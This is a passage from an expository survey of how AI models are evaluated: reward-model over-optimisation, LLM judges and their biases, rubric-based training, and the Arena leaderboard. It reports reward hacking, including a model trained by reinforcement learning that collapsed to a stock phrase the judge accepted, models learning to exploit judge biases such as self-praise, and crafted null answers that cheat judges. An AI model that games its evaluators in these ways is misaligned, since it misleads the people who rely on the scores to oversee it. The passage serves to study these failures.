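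More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues expected a larger assistant to exploit the proxy sooner. But when they compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher score. They tested only these two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

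The KL penalty is widely used, but here it raised only the proxy score at a given KL divergence, not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and PPO already limits how far each step can move the model. In theory, a KL penalty can also fail completely when extreme errors in the reward model are common enough.

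Developers can also stop after a while, collect new comparisons of the current model's replies, and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for $k$ such rounds, each covering a distance of $d/k$:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each round helps less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* repeats this conclusion, but Gao and colleagues only calculated it and left the experiment to others. They assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together.

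### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model is itself a network trained on human comparisons, and it has faults. In one example from the experiment, a user asks what is full of holes but still holds water, and a small proxy picks among the replies. With ten replies to choose from, it picks "A sponge", which is correct and gets a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000, it picks a sentence about a pothole, which gets 0.55. The extra optimisation raised the gold score even though it replaced the correct answer.

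Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want. People sometimes choose a reply that only appears to do what they asked, and may prefer one that flatters them. A proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would have shown no over-optimisation, but an assistant trained on it could still get worse for its users.

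The gold model and the proxies are also networks of the same family, so the gold model may be easier for a proxy to imitate than people are. If so, optimisation against real preferences would go wrong earlier than the curves suggest. The human ratings that Stiennon and colleagues collected support the curves' general shape, but they can't confirm the formulas.

### A new measurement in 2026

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose the quality of possible replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different replies, so the most it can do is identify the best of those. The best of many draws from a bell curve is only slightly better than the best of a few, and its advantage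 over the average grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. A limit $K$ on the KL divergence restricts the gain in a similar way. Together, these give an upper bound on the improvement:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible replies that suit a given request. The smaller term sets the limit. If $K$ is far below $\log(pM)$, the developer is wasting data. If $K$ is far above it, further optimisation can't help and may do harm. By this rule, ten times as much data justifies raising the allowed KL divergence by only about 2.3.

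To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new requests with up to 8,192 replies each, and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A line in $\log M$ did almost as well as the square root, at 99.0%, and the square root fit clearly better only for the larger proxies. The relation also held, with a looser fit, when the researchers randomly changed a third of the labels.

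If the rule is right, the gains from more data come slowly. $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and doubling its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

The variety of requests may have contributed more to the improvement than the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per request and added data by adding requests, so the proxies with the least data had seen only two different requests and those with the most had seen 1,000. They also imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed set of replies instead of training a model. They name human preferences and real training as the next things to test.

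### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the assistant on the comparisons directly. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). If you maximise a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model makes each reply's probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives:

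$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x$$

The last term cancels when you subtract the rewards of two replies to the same request. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the assistant until preferred replies have the higher implied reward, so the assistant in effect serves as its own reward model.

Over-optimisation remains in direct alignment algorithms, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They had no proxy or gold score, so they used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' replies with those in the dataset and took the win rates as the measure of quality. The formula $d(a-b\log d)$ fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

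But a quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-$n$, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a rise followed by a fall but don't show which formula is right. GPT-4, like the gold reward model, is also a substitute for human judges.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length, since models trained this way tend to write longer replies. The correction changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, were more likely to exaggerate simple features such as length.

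### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of replies whose ranking is already known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the most demanding of these benchmarks. For most of its 1,865 requests, a reward model is given one good reply and three bad ones and must score the good one highest, so guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the requests are previously unpublished questions from real users. Malik and colleagues used these to keep the benchmark separate from the tests that developers later run on the finished assistant, and checked for overlap with twenty of those tests.

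Five of the six parts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on it by scoring every right answer above every wrong one, with only small differences among the right ones. If it scored "red" far above "green", an assistant trained with it would learn to stop saying "green".

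Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79.5% but scored much higher on mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%).

Malik and colleagues then found that these scores correlated strongly with the quality of replies chosen by best-of-$n$. For PPO, the scores were helpful but not sufficient. The reward model also had to come from the same model family as the assistant, or the trained assistant could turn out much worse. Choosing the reward model at the top of the leaderboard is therefore reasonable for selecting replies but risky for training an assistant.

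Newer results are less encouraging. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether three benchmarks for personal preferences rank reward models in the same order as the results of using those models in best-of-$n$ and PPO. Its own benchmark did best, but the Spearman correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-$n$ and 0.37 for PPO. The other two benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. All these correlations are very imprecise, because the published values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that each ranking covered only six reward models. The paper's own benchmark scored above 0.9 for both uses when measured by NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of a ranking.

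Gehrmann's more basic objection to general benchmarks is that reward models for assistants are not really comparable, so one ranking can't show which is best for everyone. Each reward model has to reflect decisions such as which requests to refuse, and these differ between organisations and products.

A reward model can also pick the better reply for a bad reason, such as its length. The verdict counts as accurate, but an assistant trained on that reward model learns to write at length. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out a rationale before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts only weakly predicted how well assistants performed after training with these models. A stricter score that also reflects whether the rationale is sound predicted performance much better, with a Pearson correlation of 0.947 on the HelpSteer3 benchmark.

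## Language models as judges

Developers can ask a general-purpose language model which reply is better, instead of collecting human comparisons to train a reward model. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. It needs only a prompt, costs far less than human raters and can generate an explanation with each verdict.

### How a judge works

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two basic kinds of prompt for a language model judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10. Either prompt can include a reference answer, which helps with questions that have a correct solution.

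Pairwise comparison can detect smaller differences than single-answer grading, but covering every pair of 10 models takes 45 comparisons per question, and covering every pair of 100 takes 4,950. Single-answer grading takes one call per answer, though its scores may shift when developers replace the judge with a newer model.

The order of the two answers can change a pairwise verdict. The usual precaution is to run the judge twice, swapping the answers, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, with any other result counted as a tie. Randomising the order needs only one run per comparison and cancels the effect over many questions, but leaves individual verdicts unreliable.

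### Agreement with people

To test LLM judges, Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result helped make LLM judges popular.

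Those percentages exclude ties, which include cases where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. This removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time and two people agreed 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random verdicts. GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but the 85% overstates how far a single verdict can be trusted.

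Agreement also depended on which models GPT-4 was comparing. It was about 70% for models of similar quality and nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, so many comparisons were easy.

When GPT-4 and a rater disagreed, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed flaws the raters had missed, or its explanations may simply have been persuasive.

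Later tests were less favourable. *JudgeBench* (2024) reports scores from 50.7 to 75.0 for one GPT-4o judge, even though the judge wrote its own reference answer before comparing the two responses.

In his experiment on summaries, Gehrmann gave several language models the instructions that the human raters had received and asked, for each of 7,793 summaries, whether the article supported it. Two reasoning models agreed with each other more often than the human raters did (89% against 73%). However, a dedicated metric trained on ratings from the same collection matched the human labels better than the language models did, including those two.

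The trained metric had an advantage because it could learn the raters' habits along with their standards. Gehrmann gives quirks in the labels as one possible explanation, and cites other research in which LLM judges beat dedicated metrics in similar settings. In his own test, LLM judges also beat a strong general model for checking whether one text follows from another. They are therefore still useful where nobody has collected ratings to train a metric.

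### Measured biases

Zheng and colleagues also measured several biases. Their judges date from 2023, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models.

To measure the effect of position, the researchers ran GPT-3.5 twice on each question and had each model judge the two similar answers in both orders. This was a hard test, since even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Adding three examples of good judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the researchers point out that a consistent judge can still be wrong.

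To test whether judges favour longer answers, researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original. The longer answers contained no new information, yet Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated them better 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

Style can also raise scores quickly. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations raised its MT-Bench score, as graded by GPT-4, from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Little of the MT-Bench gain came from greater knowledge, though some of it was probably real, since the original model had not learned to answer questions in a conversation.

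The evidence that judges favour their own answers is weaker. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, later had three judges compare the same models against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while the other two judges gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. However, Mistral Large gave every model a higher win rate than the other two did, and all three ranked the models in the same order.

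A wrong answer can also mislead a judge that could solve the problem itself. In a small test on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases. It accepted 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had generated separately.

### AlpacaEval and the correction for length

AlpacaEval is a popular benchmark of 805 instructions. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answer to each instruction with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

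AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people in their data also preferred longer answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that developers could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers in ways that would probably not work on people.

Dubois and colleagues showed how easy this was by adding one sentence to the prompt, asking the model either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the resulting win rates in per cent, before and after their proposed correction.

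| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, corrected | Standard, raw | Standard, corrected | Detailed, raw | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. For each model, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

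$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\theta+\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{s}\big)+\psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction $x$, and $\psi$ measures how much that difficulty affects the model relative to the baseline. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero.

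Suppose $\theta$ is −0.4, $\phi$ is 0.8, difficulty has no effect, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted raw win rate is then $\sigma(-0.4+0.8\times0.76)$, or 55%, so the model appears better than the baseline. Without the length term, the predicted rate is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%.

The correction raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The comparison covered 38 models, and the improvement could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). Proprietary models, which tend to write shorter answers, generally moved up the ranking. Some open models trained with human feedback fell the most, which would make sense if their developers had been optimising for AlpacaEval. The same regression can include other features, such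 as lists, and Chatbot Arena later adopted a similar correction for style.

Length still affects the corrected scores. Claude 2.1's score ranges from 18.2% to 30.3% in the table, though some of that difference may be deserved, because a detailed answer can contain useful information that a concise one leaves out. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the requested length.

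Correcting for length also creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut a model's weak answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of $\phi$, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

### Credit for answers with no content

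*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from MT-Bench's) tested judges with "null models", which give the same irrelevant answer to every question. Constant answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Without needing to see AlpacaEval's questions, the researchers then designed a constant answer that exploited how the judge processes its prompt. It reached a corrected win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard.

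The raw win rate was 76.9%. The length correction added almost ten points because the worthless answer was short. The same approach scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.96 for the best genuine model.

Anyone who read such a submission would notice the fraud, so these results are more relevant to security than to the gradual loss of agreement that comes with ordinary optimisation. But a model can also learn to exploit similar weaknesses by accident during training, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model with reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, using Qwen2.5-72B to judge whether each response matched the reference answer. The training collapsed. The model's responses shrank to a stock opening phrase with no solution, and the judge kept marking them as correct.

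Zhao and colleagues then tried ten trivial responses, such as a single punctuation mark, on a range of judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these responses 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. The average understates the danger in training, because a model can learn to give whichever response works best. GPT-4o accepted the most successful one 29% of the time.

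Larger judges were not necessarily better at rejecting trivial responses. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 9% of them, far fewer than the version ten times its size. Asking judges to reason step by step or taking a majority vote did not reliably help either.

Training the judge on this kind of failure worked much better. The researchers took the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Judges trained on this mixture accepted almost none of the ten trivial responses, even though none were in the training data. They still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. But the judges were tested on a fixed list, and a model trained against them for long enough might find other responses that they wrongly accept.

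A language model judge's agreement with human ratings does not show how easily it can be manipulated. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that LLM judges correlated best with human ratings but were easier to manipulate than metrics designed to resist strategic changes to a text.

### Rubrics

When an LLM judge is asked only to pick the better answer, its biases can strongly affect the choice. A rubric narrows the task by listing the criteria a good answer should meet. HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote separate criteria for each one. An LLM judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the weights of those criteria determine the score.

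In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared how GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply such criteria with how medical and science experts do. The three models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's performance on criteria that a response meets and on those it doesn't. These scores are in the range of agreement between human raters reported for HealthBench and a similar benchmark, PRBench, so strong judges match experts about as well as experts match each other.

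Writing good criteria is harder when the judge has to assess an AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task. An agent can confirm a booking that never went through, and a judge that reads only the transcript may count the task as completed. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this problem called RubricForge. A language model repeatedly rewrites the judge's rubric so that the verdicts better match the known outcomes of a set of agent runs. The researchers then freeze the rubric and use it on new runs.

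On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed runs with the RubricForge rubric and 17.3% with a generic prompt. Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half as many false passes, but it is a reduction of a third and amounts to only three runs. Those three runs also account for the whole difference in overall agreement, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.248), so the reduction in false passes isn't significant either. The study also used one 7-billion-parameter model as both agent and judge. The researchers are right that false passes deserve separate attention, since failing a working agent leads to a retry while passing a broken one may put it into use, but they have too few results to show that RubricForge reduces false passes.

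### Training on rubrics

Developers increasingly use rubrics as rewards for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward from the weight $w_k$ of each criterion and the judge's verdict $g_k$, which is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Undesirable features have negative weights:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

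Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and a rubric gives 5 points for naming the interaction, 3 for suggesting a pharmacist and −2 for advising a change of dose. A reply that only names the interaction scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. A reply that names the interaction and suggests a pharmacist gets the full score of 1, even if it also invents a side effect, because the rubric has no item for side effects.

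Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with two different judges and checked the results with a panel of the three stronger models. The cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, initially agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. During training, the researchers regularly measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three panel models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

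Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They passed responses that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for statements that a response had only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Using a better judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

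One likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 9% for avoiding faults or getting facts right. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer needs, but not every possible error. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench also mostly rewarded inclusion, but the split was less uneven, at 76% to 23%.

The panel consists of language models, so people might disagree with its verdicts. But length bias is unlikely to explain why the panel preferred the original model's answers, because judges usually favour longer answers and the trained model's were much longer.

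In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a judge's biases more directly by adding known ones. A second judge gave a bonus whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a certain layout or praise of itself. They tried four biases on two datasets, and the model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any bonus raised it to 47.4.

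Their results also show that a second LLM judge can miss the damage. When they trained a model on general instructions with a bonus for self-praise, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to compare answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewarded some of the same habits as the training did.

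Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make a rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random subset of its criteria at each training step. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, as a held-out evaluator. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians, the score from Claude for the ordinary training run peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 steps, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score from Claude over the last 200 steps to 30.1%.

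The benefit was larger on science questions, where the late average rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. But Claude's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points in the ordinary run. Randomly omitting criteria makes any particular one harder to exploit, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes fixing defects in the rubrics before training.

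## Public voting: the Arena leaderboard

Arena is a website where people vote on the answers of AI models. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, then became LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Leaderboard Illusion* as the de facto standard for comparing generative models. Scores come directly from people's votes, without a judge model or rubric, but developers can still raise them by tuning a model to voters' preferences, or by testing many versions and publishing only the best.

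### From votes to scores

A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Users bring new prompts every day, so developers can't simply memorise the test. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes to estimate each model's strength, then converts the strengths to the scale used for chess ratings, where a difference of 1 in strength is about 174 points. A model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning, and one with a 400-point lead has a 91% chance.

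The leaders are much closer together than that. On 12 October 2026 the top two text models were Gemini 4 Argon with 1,525 points and Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,507, according to *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. An 18-point gap gives the leader a 53% chance of winning a vote between the two. In Arena's (2026) table of 22 November, which covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, Gemini 4 Carbon led Argon by 1,527 to 1,520, a 51% chance. Only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth, so the leader would beat the fifteenth model 55% of the time.

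Chance alone can produce gaps of this size. Suppose a model gets $n$ votes against opponents of similar strength. The standard error of its win rate is $0.5/\sqrt n$. Near even odds, each point is worth about 0.144 percentage points of winning probability, so the standard error of the score is:

$$\sigma\approx\frac{347}{\sqrt n}\ \text{points}$$

For Carbon's 4,255 votes, this is 5.3 points, or a 95% interval of about ±10, which matches the ±10 in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Argon had 28,856 votes and an interval of ±5. Combining the two intervals puts Carbon's lead at 7 ± 11 points, so Argon may still be the more popular model. The October lead of 18 ± 12 points was more secure.

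### Fragile rankings and rigged votes

These intervals estimate how much a score would vary if a different random sample of people had voted. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2025) instead looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two changed the leader.

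The researchers chose those votes for their effect, and two votes picked at random would almost never matter. Some votes carry more weight because unexpected results move Bradley–Terry scores more than expected ones. If a model should beat a weak opponent 95% of the time, a loss pulls its score down nearly twice as hard as a loss to an equal. When the two leaders are almost tied, a couple of upsets can decide the order. The result is a reason to treat close models as tied, and it doesn't suggest that anyone cheated.

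Voters can also cheat. They don't see the models' names, but someone who recognises a model's answers, or gets it to reveal its name, can vote for it every time. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min et al., 2025) showed in simulations that rigged votes could raise a model's rank, even when they were cast in battles between other models.

Arena filters the votes to make this harder. Since July 2025 it has used a language model to find prompts that try to expose a model's identity, and it discards the votes on those prompts, less than 4% of the total. In September 2025 it began removing users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Such a filter catches careless voters as well as dishonest ones, but it has no effect on a developer whose model wins honest votes.

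### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *llama 4*, Meta claimed an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

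The downloadable version behaved differently from the experimental one. After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 battles with the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *metas llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena then tested the released model, which placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post showing it in 32nd place. In November 2026 it was 260th, though newer models account for much of that drop.

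In the statement that Willison (2025) reprinted, LMArena wrote that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference, and promised to update its own policies. AI News reports that LMArena also apologised.

Meta told The Verge that it was trying out many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". But the leaderboard didn't show that the score belonged to a different model from the one readers could download.

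A rule can fix the labelling problem. The problem with the votes is harder to fix because nobody tampered with them. People did prefer the experimental version's answers, at least when comparing two replies on a screen. A month earlier, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had warned that models could overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Arena.

### Style control

Arena's main defence against this is a statistical correction called style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) introduced in *Does Style Matter?*. It resembles the length correction for AlpacaEval, but applies it to human votes. The original version measured the length of each answer and counted its headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For each of these features $k$, let $z_k$ be the scaled difference between the two answers. The correction adds these differences to the Bradley–Terry model:

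$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma\Big(s_i-s_j+\sum_k\phi_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the fitted coefficient $\phi_k$ measures how much feature $k$ sways voters. Arena ranks the models by their strengths $s$ alone.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival. Its log-odds of winning are 0.41, a lead of 70 points. If the regression attributes 0.25 of that to longer answers with more lists, 0.16 remains and the lead shrinks to 27 points.

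When Arena introduced the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Some small models had evidently ranked higher partly because of how their answers were presented.

Like the length correction, style control can remove credit that a model has earned, since a list may be the clearest way to answer a question. It also corrects only for the features it measures, which originally didn't include emoji or a cheerful tone, both of which the experimental Llama 4 used. In August 2025 Arena found that style had different effects on its web search leaderboard, and went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model there while it investigated.

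Arena has since used the same technique for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias before counting the votes.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Singh and colleagues examined 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased models on Arena under false names and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 in one month before the Llama 4 release. The team discloses that more than half of its members work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

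As with best-of-$n$ selection of outputs, keeping the highest of several noisy scores inflates it, even if all the versions are identical. If $R$ is the true score and $\sigma$ the standard error, then on average:

$$\mathbb E[\text{best of }n]=R+c_n\,\sigma$$

Here $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With the standard error worked out above, the inflation in points is:

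| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by submitting the same model twice. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the two scores were 1,069 and 1,054, with intervals of about 20 points either way. LMArena correctly objects that the gap is ordinary statistical noise, but a developer who can choose between the two scores still gains from it.

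The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that testing ten versions gains about 100 points. LMArena replied that this figure depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

If the versions are identical, LMArena's estimate is much more accurate and is close to the 14 points in the table. A gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of 65 points, and chance would produce a spread that wide only if each version had about 30 votes.

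An 11-point gain raises a model's chance of winning a vote by less than two percentage points, but the leaderboard was so crowded in November 2026 that the same gain would have lifted the model in 13th place into a tie for fifth.

LMArena also argues that the inflation disappears as new votes come in. If a developer picks the best of ten versions after 1,000 votes each, its score starts out 17 points too high. Combining those votes with 2,000 new ones reduces the error to about 6 points, and with 9,000 new ones to less than 2. By then, though, the developer has already announced the model with the higher score.

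This defence addresses only random error. Real versions differ, and some may please voters more because they write longer or friendlier answers. A developer who tests 27 versions can find the one Arena's voters like best, and that version will keep its lead however many new votes the same public casts. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, but that is true only to the extent that votes reflect quality, which the Llama 4 episode put in doubt.

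### Who gets the data

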